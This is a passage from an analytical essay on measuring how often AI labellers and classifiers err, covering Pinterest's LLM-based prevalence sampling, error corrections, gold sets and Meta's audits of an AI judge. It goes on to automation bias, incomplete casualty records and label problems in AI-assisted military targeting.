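Pinterest has published much more about its method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run every day for over a year.

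The system first gives each item that users saw that day a weight,

*w* = views × (risk score + a small constant),

and draws a sample in which items with larger weights are more likely to appear. The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses for enforcement. Items without a score receive a typical one, and the constant ensures that no item has a zero chance. A large language model then labels each sampled item. It receives the image or video frames, the text and a description of the policy that experts have reviewed, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

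Finally, the system uses inverse-probability weighting to undo the uneven sampling. With Pinterest's usual settings, the views cancel out, and the estimate is approximately

prevalence = Σ(*Y*/*s*) ÷ Σ(1/*s*),

where *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the risk score. A violation with a score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

An example with only two scores shows the benefit of the weighting. Suppose users view items a million times, 995 of those views are of violating items, and the system draws 10,000 items for labelling.

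| Risk score | Views | Violating views | Items labelled | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 | 3,356 | 168 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 | 495 | 6,644 | 3 |

The sample contains about 171 violations, compared with 10 in a sample weighted by views alone, and the formula still gives the correct prevalence of about 0.1%. But the typical error falls only from 32% of the estimate to 27%, because the three low-scoring violations account for half of the estimate. The method helps much less when the enforcement models miss many violations.

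In actual use, weighting by risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. When Dobi and colleagues simulated less accurate scores, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its confidence interval widened by up to 63%. A blind spot in the sampling scores therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, whereas a blind spot in the model that assigns the labels can bias it.

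The labels cost less than a tenth of what human review did. Depending on the policy, Pinterest collects 10,000 to 100,000 a day and can detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Its system alerts an employee when the weekly change is large enough. Pinterest previously measured prevalence monthly or quarterly, and a short surge almost disappears in a quarterly average. If violations triple for one week out of 13, the quarterly figure rises by only 15%, and the company learns of it long after the surge has ended.

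### Correcting for the machine's mistakes

Cheap labels can still be wrong. Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, the share of innocent views that it marks as violating. Then

measured prevalence = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Suppose θ is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%,

almost twice the true value, although the labeller is right about 99.9% of innocent views. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the result by only 0.01 points. For this reason, Pinterest's engineers adjust the instructions they give the model mainly to reduce false positives. Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives are usually borderline items that users might also dislike, which makes the error less misleading but does not remove it.

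If Pinterest knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

θ = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Here the correction gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But somebody has to measure *f*, the false positive rate. To know a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people must label about 15,000 innocent views, of which the model will have wrongly marked about 15. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Reducing the uncertainty in *f* to 0.01 points would take 25 times as many labels.

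With 15,000 human labels from a simple random sample, the platform could also measure prevalence directly. The sample would include about 15 violations, which gives an estimate of 0.1% plus or minus 0.05 percentage points. Using the labels to correct the machine's result for a single day therefore saves no human labeling. The platform saves labeling when it uses the same error rates to correct results for weeks or months, which works only while those rates stay stable.

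Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the size of change Pinterest wants to detect. In the example, *f* is more than half of the measured prevalence, so the correction would apply. To be confident that *f* was below a tenth of the measured prevalence, people would have to check about 16,000 innocent views and find no false positives.

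Experts can remove false positives with less work by reviewing only the views the model marks as violating. If the model labels 100,000 random views, it marks about 190 as violating, and experts who read those would confirm 90 and reject 100. Pinterest does something similar. When an alert goes off, it sends the items with the most influence on the estimate to its policy experts before accepting that the change is real.

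But like labels from the flagged queue, these checks provide no information about the violations the model missed. Ninety confirmed violations in 100,000 views mean a prevalence of 0.1% if the model detects 90% of violations, but 0.18% if it detects 50%. To find the missed violations, people have to check views that the model labeled as non-violating.

Pinterest therefore sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers. It draws this subset with the same known probabilities as the main sample, so the error rates apply to what users saw. In a simple random check of 15,000 views with a true prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers should find one or two violations that the model missed if its sensitivity is 90%, or seven or eight if it has fallen to 50%. The check would probably reveal such a large drop, but it could easily fail to detect a fall to 80%. Reviewers' mistakes add further uncertainty,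 so experts need to recheck the cases where the reviewer and the model disagree.

Machine labelling thus reduces the number of human labels a platform needs, because people no longer have to label a fresh sample for every measurement. The platform still needs some human labels to keep checking the machine's accuracy.

### Blind spots shared with enforcement

A labeller's sensitivity can fall even if the labeller doesn't change. Suppose a platform uses the same language model to remove posts and to measure prevalence. The model can detect some violations but not others, and it makes no false positives. Some detectable violations still appear in the sample because users saw them before the platform removed them.

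| Violating views per million | Recognisable | Unrecognisable | True total | Measured total | Labeller's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model enforces | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| After it starts | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Later, as evasion spreads | 200 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 33% |

The model reduced violating views by 60%, but the measurement shows a 75% fall and then no change when views rise by 50%. Measuring every day would not help, because each sample would repeat the mistake. Correcting with the sensitivity measured before the change would give 250 violating views in both later periods, so a platform has to remeasure the labeller's sensitivity after each major change in enforcement.

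Pinterest uses enforcement models only to select the sample and a separate language model to label it. This separation probably reduces this risk, though both models may still fail on the same new slang or coded image. Meta uses language models for enforcement and AI for measurement, but does not specify in its overview whether they are the same models.

Another Pinterest system shows how a measurement can exaggerate the success of an intervention based on the same signal. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) estimate prevalence in product experiments from a classifier's scores, without labelling new items for each experiment. They use the daily language-model labels to estimate the share of items at each score that belong to a category. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores in two content categories. Prevalence fell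 by 27% and 36% according to the score-based estimate, but by 19% and 24% when the language model labelled items directly.

The differences could be due to chance, but they would also arise if Pinterest's recommendations replaced the filtered items with similar ones that the classifier failed to recognise. One score-based estimate in this experiment, 0.87%, was below the direct labels' lower confidence limit of 0.91%, although Xu and colleagues write that all the estimates fell within the direct labels' confidence intervals. Across about 300 checks, the confidence interval of the score-based estimate contained the directly labelled figure 92% of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, both methods share any remaining errors by the language model, so agreement between them is not evidence that its labels are right.

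### Keeping a gold set current

Pinterest also tests its labellers against gold sets. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company keeps these sets up to date. Candidate items come from sources including user reports and prevalence samples. A separate model uses each item's image to predict how likely the item is to be in the gold set already, and policy specialists label the items with low scores. This directs their time to content unlike what they have already labelled. The company tracks coverage by dividing images into 256 groups and counting how many of the groups appear in the gold set. Because this approach relies on images, an item whose caption breaks policy might seem covered if its image looks ordinary.

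The company keeps numbered versions of each gold set. It tests the language model on newly added items to see whether it can handle new content, and reruns the same model on an old version to detect technical faults. If the results on the old version change, the content cannot be the cause. A poor result on new items is harder to interpret because the selection favours unusual items, so the model may still be doing well on ordinary ones.

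When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the gold set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items the change affects.

A gold set deliberately contains many difficult cases, so the false positive rate measured on it cannot be used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one set of instructions had a false positive rate 47.7 percentage points higher than that of a single non-expert reviewer. If it made mistakes that often on everything users saw, nearly half of all views would appear to break the rules. The gold set is better for comparing labellers than for predicting how often they will be wrong in ordinary use.

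Those comparisons matter whenever Pinterest replaces the model. On a gold set for one policy, Dobi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points less. Newer models have since replaced both, but the 18-point gap shows how much a switch can matter. Replacing a labeller that catches 90% of violations with one that catches 72% would lower measured prevalence by about a fifth, even if false positives and the content stayed the same. Pinterest tries to prevent such label drift by fixing the model version where possible and testing every update.

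### Blind review of an AI judge

Luo and Gao (2026), two Meta employees, provide evidence on how badly an unchecked AI labeller can perform. Their paper, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, evaluates a language model that judges whether customer-service chatbots have done their job. The statistical problem is the same as in content moderation. Their main measure is *r* − *f*, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses at random. If the error rates stay stable, *r* − *f* is also the fraction of any real change that appears in the measurement.

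The team first compared the AI judge with independently audited labels after it had been in use for more than a year. For failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations, the judge scored −0.022, no better than chance. Tests of its individual components had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been compensating for its errors. Repeated revisions raised the score to 0.55, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.5 points. For failures caused by missing business information, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.69. People working with the judge's help scored 0.61 on chatbot limitations and 0.55 on missing information.

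In the review process that Luo and Gao describe, a person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's answer. If the two labels match, the label is final. If they differ, a more experienced reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. Senior annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and the settled disagreements help renew the gold sets. This concentrates expert time on disputed cases, but when the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, the case doesn't go to the more experienced reviewer. If each misses 20% of failures independently, both miss 4% of all failures, and those get the wrong final label. That share rises to 20% if they miss the same failures.

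The human labels needed as much attention as the machine's. The team also slips gold-set cases into the reviewers' normal queue without telling them, much as Evans and colleagues proposed for radiologists. Regular gold-set tests led to reviewers being reassigned more than 70 times. On one product, checks found that reviewers' sensitivity to missing business information had fallen to 24%. It recovered to 81% after the team intervened.

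Over four and a half months of continuous measurement, both the judge and the reviewers improved. They shared guidelines, gold sets and discussions of their disagreements, so Luo and Gao cannot separate the causes of the improvement. Later, the reviewers' labels matched the audited labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' performance from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, because the audit no longer provided an informative comparison.

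## Evidence from military systems and military participants

The only direct evidence about targeting comes from a few experiments, investigations of old accidents and officials' remarks about current software. The best outcome labels come from journalists and human rights groups who have visited the sites of air strikes.

### Advice about an unknown aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still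 in testing.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with a person's background in AI, measured as an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The researchers' model predicts that people at the bottom of the scale change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those at the top 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The figure for the top of the scale is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on very few people. Only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

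The percentages also count every change of answer, including changes for the better. In the practice rounds, participants identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice better. Nearly 70% of their changes corrected a mistake, compared with around 50% for those with the least background.

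### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

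| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They were also much better at the task, which gave them a reason to trust their own answers, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This difference is hard to attribute to the academy's training, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the gap.

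They interpret the last row of the table as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice, and conclude that cadets are as prone to it as the public. The figure is too high for that interpretation. If about half of the recommendations were correct, as the design implies, it would mean that participants rejected roughly nine out of ten correct ones. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

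Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the result shows that cadets believe what they are told about testing, and an army that overstated its test results could mislead them.

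The experiment probably makes people look more resistant to automation bias than they would be in real targeting. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas software that highlights objects in an image shows its answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Those are the errors that matter most when people see only the items a machine has flagged.

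The time people spend on each decision in real operations is disputed. Some reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target suggested by a system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. Both can identify a target and fire at it without human input, or leave either step to the crew. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the two systems to show that organisations can treat similar machines very differently.

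The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile defence system made automatic engagement the default, partly because crews have little time to react to a ballistic missile. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in the system, and critics said their training emphasised drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a target the system had misidentified.

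Breaking Defense reports that the second aircraft, a US Navy F-18, was lost after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. The Army psychologist John Hawley, who had 35 years of experience with Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Automation bias was one of several causes. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures. These included displays and software unsuited to the mission, and even a sceptical operator can do little if the screen doesn't show what is wrong.

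The Navy relied more on its sailors, several of whom help to identify each aircraft even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. This did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

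Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress. As evidence that the Navy was sceptical, they cite, among other things, a training manual that warns of faulty identification equipment. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it cannot show what the crew had learned, and the accident itself may have made the Navy more cautious. It is also unclear whether the crew misread Aegis or distrusted it. The 2024 study says they did not seem to recognise the information, while the 2026 paper on cadets says they rejected it. Training people to trust the system more would help only if the problem was distrust.

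These accidents show that a person's approval can fail as a safeguard, but not how often it does. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot units fired 11 times in 2003, and two of those launches hit allied aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few launches the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure also leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews correctly left alone. If there had been 2,000 such aircraft, the crews would have made a fatal mistake with about one friendly aircraft in 1,000.

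Investigators learned of these mistakes because an air force notices when its own aircraft do not return, and the loss of an airliner is impossible to hide. Misidentifying someone on the ground may leave no comparable record.

### Maven and its labels

Maven began as a Pentagon project to find objects in surveillance imagery automatically. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, now runs part of it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users and had made targeting substantially faster in exercises. In the 2026 war against Iran, Palantir's related platform, the Maven Smart System, reportedly gave American commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

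Some machine-generated intelligence products now reach commanders and political leaders without an analyst having worked on them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that NGA puts a standard notice on each one saying that it "has not been touched by human hands". The analyst who would once have produced the first human label is no longer involved, although an intelligence product is not a decision to strike, and other people may examine a target before anyone attacks it.

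NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's models as at least as accurate as humans at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. An outsider would need to know who labelled the test images, and whether they had seen the model's answers, to evaluate that statement. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing labellers the model's answers greatly inflated GPT-4's score. An average could also hide poor results on unusual objects or in unfamiliar terrain.

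It remains unclear who labels the imagery for Maven, how engineers retrain its models, and whether an analyst's approval of a detection later serves as a label. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that the agency was starting to train the best commercial models "on the corpus of NGA reporting". These are probably language models rather than image detectors like Maven's, but the plan reuses analysts' past judgements as training data.

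The notice on machine-made products could help engineers leave those products out of the training data. But it would not identify reports that an analyst wrote after looking at a machine's detections. If those detections had swayed the analyst, the report would pass that influence on to the next model while appearing to be a purely human judgement. Reports are also likely to be a poor source of negative labels, since analysts have little reason to write about every ordinary truck they dismissed.

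### Official counts and visits to the ruins

A military can learn that it has struck the wrong target if somebody finds out who was there. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where an American-led coalition was fighting the Islamic State. Between April 2016 and June 2017, they interviewed witnesses at these sites, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. They also asked the coalition's analysts about all 103 strikes they could identify in three areas.

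About one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition recorded civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). If the higher rate held for the whole campaign, about 2,800 strikes would have killed civilians, and the coalition would have recorded only 3% of them.

The list resembles an audit sample, because the reporters checked each strike whether or not the coalition had recorded civilian deaths. But they did not choose the three areas at random, and strikes on towns are presumably more dangerous to civilians than strikes in open country. With 103 strikes, the true rate could be between about 12% and 28%, allowing for chance alone. Even 12% is nearly 20 times the official figure, so chance cannot explain the gap, though a difference in the kinds of places struck might explain part of it.

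The figure is also not an error rate for target identification. Khan and Gopal found that some victims had been near a legitimate target, but in many other cases the coalition seemed to have mistaken civilians for fighters because of flawed or outdated intelligence. In the first kind of strike, a classifier could identify the target correctly and a neighbour would still die. If it wrongly picked out an empty house, the mistake would not appear in any casualty count because nobody would die.

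A mistaken strike can be recorded as a success. In September 2015 the coalition published a video of its aircraft destroying what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed four members of the family. The coalition counted the dead as Islamic State fighters until the reporters raised the case. An engineer who used such records to train a classifier would have labelled the two homes as a correctly identified bomb factory.

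The military's files contain evidence of similar failures. In 2021 *The New York Times* published an investigation based on more than 1,300 Pentagon reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the reports revealed flawed intelligence and rushed targeting, and the newspaper found hundreds of deaths that were not in them. The reports are selective labels, because the Pentagon produced one only after somebody had raised a possible case.

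The gap looks smaller for the American air campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement in spring 2025. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* counts 153 civilians killed. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counts 208, partly from site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights. However, this comparison uses deaths and the one for Iraq uses strikes, and a military can count most of the deaths while missing most of the strikes that caused them. All 153 official deaths occurred in three strikes, one of which killed 80 people at a port. Another 15 incidents were still under assessment in February 2026.

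American investigators visited none of the three sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports. For one strike, near Saada, the table in the published account lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total falls from 153 deaths to 132.

Even good investigations can produce labels too late to help with the model in use at the time. The same report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from a strike in Somalia that April. These labels took more than seven years, whereas interval cancers can take two years to appear. In the Somali case, information from civil society groups prompted the military to open a new assessment and re-examine its footage with new methods, which shows that stored footage can be worth labelling again.

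Some disagreements are about how to define the label "civilian", and investigating what happened would not settle them. The department reports no civilian casualties in 2025 from its operations in Latin America and the surrounding seas, where it began attacking boats that it says belonged to "narco-terrorists". The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the people on those boats as civilians.

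### The offices that collect casualty data

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, drawing on nine earlier studies by organizations including the RAND Corporation. According to ProPublica, about 200 people eventually worked on it. The most important part for the supply of labels was a database, due to enter use in October 2025, that would store reports of civilian harm from different commands in a standard form.

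The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Army had stopped paying for the database before it was finished. Officials had proposed in February 2025 to scrap or shrink much of the programme. By April 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but many commands had already lost or reassigned their staff. The Army also stopped funding instructors for "red teams", whose job includes challenging a target identification before a strike. These teams are probably the closest military equivalent of a second radiologist.

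Besides the cuts, the Inspector General blames slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action. Commands still needed common standards for positive identification, the judgement that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. Without those standards, two commands might record the same evidence differently, and a database would combine labels with different meanings. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, disputed several findings and said that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

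The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up to supply expertise to the commands, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. The monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties in Venezuela to the command responsible for that region, and learned that the command had no way to receive it. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

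The remaining staff have turned to AI. The center developed a prototype assistant that analyses data on civilians in an area of operations, and it reportedly cut assessment time by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official told The Intercept that another of the center's tools, built on the Maven Smart System, gave civilians better protection. That may be true, but the assistant's time saving does not show whether its assessments were right. Checking that would require comparing them with what investigators later found on the ground.

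In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there. Many of its reports may be wrong or involve other forces, but Central Command has one person assigned to work on civilian harm and will struggle to check them.

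## Which civilian findings carry over to targeting

Few strikes ever receive an outcome label, so anyone judging AI-assisted targeting has to use evidence from content moderation and medical screening. How far that evidence applies depends on what the three kinds of work have in common.

| | Content moderation | Breast screening | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Almost none | Biopsies, and interval cancers within about two years | Few, from investigations that can take years |
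| Similar cases | Billions of posts a day | Hundreds of thousands of examinations in a large programme | Thousands of strikes in a campaign, in varied settings |
| Definition of a positive | Changes with company policy | Mostly stable | Stable for a type of tank, unstable for people and buildings |
| Opponents who adapt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time per decision | Often seconds | Usually under a minute | Seconds in air defence, hours or longer for planned strikes |
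| Gravest error | Usually a harmful post left up | A missed cancer | An attack on civilians or friendly forces |
| Who outside can compel a check | Regulators, and users through complaints | Medical regulators | Mainly the legislature |

People can usually agree on whether an object is a particular type of tank, just as pathologists can usually agree on whether a sample shows cancer. Deciding whether a man on a motorcycle is a fighter is more like content moderation, because the answer depends on what he has been doing and on the rules in force.

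Opponents try to evade the classifier in both moderation and war, but the consequences differ. A spammer who adopts a new code word mostly causes the classifier to miss spam. If fighters start moving weapons in ordinary vans, engineers may retrain the classifier to flag such vans, and it will then also nominate more civilian vans as targets, which can increase the risk to civilians.

Targeting also provides fewer similar cases to learn from. A platform can collect thousands of examples of a new slur within days. Of the coalition's 14,000 strikes in Iraq, only dozens may have targeted a given kind of building seen through a given kind of sensor. An error rate from one campaign may also be a poor guide to the next, where the terrain and the enemy's equipment are different.

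### The error that a reviewer sees

When moderation or screening software wrongly clears a post or a mammogram, nobody reads it, so nobody notices the mistake. In targeting, the gravest error is for the software to wrongly nominate a person or object for attack. As long as the rules require a person's approval, somebody looks at that nomination before the attack. Experiments on how well people review flagged cases therefore apply to targeting more directly than estimates of how many cancers remain among unread mammograms.

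Missed targets also matter, because a rocket launcher the software overlooks may kill people the next day. But firing reveals the launcher, so an army learns about some of its misses in a way that a content moderation platform does not.

An analyst can look at a wrong nomination without recognising that it is wrong. A moderator usually has the whole post on the screen, but an analyst watching a house from above can't see who is inside, however carefully they look. Mammography has the same limitation, but a radiologist who is unsure can call the woman back for more tests. An analyst can ask for more surveillance if there is time and a drone is available.

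The distinction also reverses when the software searches for civilians instead of targets. Suppose a program checks 1,000 planned strike sites for signs of civilians, who are present at 100, and detects them at 90. If staff re-examine only the sites it flags, nobody reviews the ten where it missed civilians. These misses are the gravest errors, so the findings on unread negatives apply in full. An armed force that used AI both to nominate targets and to check their surroundings for civilians would face both problems.

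A mistaken strike can also destroy the evidence needed to correct the target's label. A platform can restore a removed post, and a pathologist can re-examine the same tissue. An air strike can destroy the building and kill the people who could have explained what it was for. Those with the most reason to appeal are often unable to. Footage from before the strike survives if the military keeps it, but it shows only what the sensor could detect.

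### Selected records and random samples

One argument for applying the civilian findings to targeting is that the mechanisms are statistical or psychological and do not depend on the subject. A model trained on selected cases learns about those cases, whether they are posts or trucks. People miss rare targets in both artificial search tasks and real mammograms, so it would be surprising if image analysts did not miss them too. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared civilian and military automation in case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and the Patriot and Aegis systems. The case studies suggest that automation bias can arise in all of these settings, but not that it is equally strong in each.

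The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a mechanism can carry over while its size and direction change. Selective labels are an example. In moderation, the worst gap in the record is among the posts that nobody flagged. In targeting, the more dangerous gap is among the nominations that people approved. An invented case shows how it arises:

| | Valid targets | Wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|
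| Nominated by software | 900 | 100 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 90 | 60 |
| Approved and struck | 810 | 40 |
| Later found to be mistakes | 0 | 8 |

Investigators find the eight mistakes because somebody complained about those strikes. The official record contains eight mistakes in 850 strikes, or 0.9%, when the true rate is 4.7%. If engineers treat approval as a positive label and correct the eight known mistakes, the other 32 wrong nominations remain in the training data as examples of valid targets. The 90 valid targets that reviewers rejected become examples of non-targets, and perhaps nobody will learn that those rejections were wrong.

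The remedy for moderation, labelling a random sample of objects that the software ignored, would not find any of the 32. The 32 resemble the false positives in the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, where a wrong prediction led to a death that seemed to confirm it. The same thing can happen in war if a military records everyone killed in an approved strike as a fighter. The selective-labels problem therefore carries over if engineers train on approvals or strike reports. Outsiders do not know whether Maven's engineers do.

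Audit sampling partly carries over to targeting, and in one respect it is easier there. The gravest errors are among the nominations, so auditors can sample those instead of searching a whole landscape for missed objects. If 2% of nominations were wrong, a random sample of about 750 would be enough to measure the rate to within one percentage point. The auditors could work from stored footage, so the check would not delay any operation. They could also judge the footage without seeing the software's answer or the result of the strike.

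The calculation assumes that the auditors can find the right answer. If they see only the footage that misled the original analyst, they may repeat the mistake, and the audit will measure how consistent the analysts are. A better audit would send investigators to a random sample of strike sites, as Khan and Gopal came close to doing in Iraq. That requires access on the ground, which American investigators lacked in Yemen. Sites that are safe to visit also may not be typical of the rest.

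The military also can't audit rejected nominations by attacking a random sample of them, the way a lender could approve a few rejected loan applications at random. It has to label them using further surveillance or later events.

### Trust, rare mistakes and lost skill

Automation bias is the civilian finding with the strongest case for carrying over to targeting, because researchers have tested it on a military population. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but they still followed some of it. The direction of the effect therefore carries over, but the figures from mammography and from the cadets are not a sound basis for predicting how many wrong nominations an experienced analyst would approve.

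Applying the civilian findings to targeting also means assuming that the reviewer has little time and little evidence beyond what the machine shows. That assumption fits air defence and attacks on fleeting targets better than it fits a strike that a staff plans for days. Extra days help only if the staff use them to look for new evidence, because a file built around the software's original nomination may grow without becoming any more independent of it.

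The prevalence effect carries over with a change of direction. In screening, cancers are rare and readers tend to miss them. In a queue of nominations from good software, valid targets are common and mistakes are rare, so the reviewer is in effect searching for the rare mistake. Suppose reviewers miss wrong nominations as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed targets, 16% of the time when one case in ten is wrong and 30% when one in a hundred is:

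| | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations that reviewers approve | 16 | 3 |

The better software is still much safer, but a tenfold cut in its errors reduces the mistakes that get through only about fivefold, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. An official who multiplied the new software's error rate by the reviewers' old miss rate would expect 1.6 mistakes to get through, when the actual number would be three.

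This assumes that approving targets is psychologically like searching pictures for hidden objects. Reviewers may see their task as confirming targets rather than finding mistakes, but the effect would still favor approval. An analyst who knows that nearly every nomination is valid could become more likely to say yes, as radiologists did when half the mammograms showed cancer.

Evans and colleagues' remedy of slipping known cases into the normal workload would be valuable in targeting. A staff could add images of objects it knows to be harmless and count how many the analysts approve. The method is riskier than in a hospital because the staff would have to remove these test cases before they reached anyone who could order an attack.

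The evidence for deskilling is weak even in medicine, so the finding does not yet carry over to targeting. Deskilling is still plausible among analysts who stop searching imagery themselves. Because military staff often change posts every few years, a unit could lose a skill without any individual losing it, if the people who had learned to work unaided left and their replacements had always used the software. The colonoscopy studies could not have detected this kind of loss, because they followed doctors who were already trained or measured them over short periods.

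*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft Senate defence bill would direct the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". For units that already use Maven, it may be too late to measure how skilled the analysts were before they started using it.

### When the definition of a mistake changes

Label drift probably affects targeting more than screening, at least for people and buildings. Rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force, can change between campaigns or within one, so the same truck with the same men in it might get one label in March and another in April. The finding carries over if the label concerns someone's status or behaviour. The label "this is a T-72 tank" should be almost as stable as a diagnosis of cancer.

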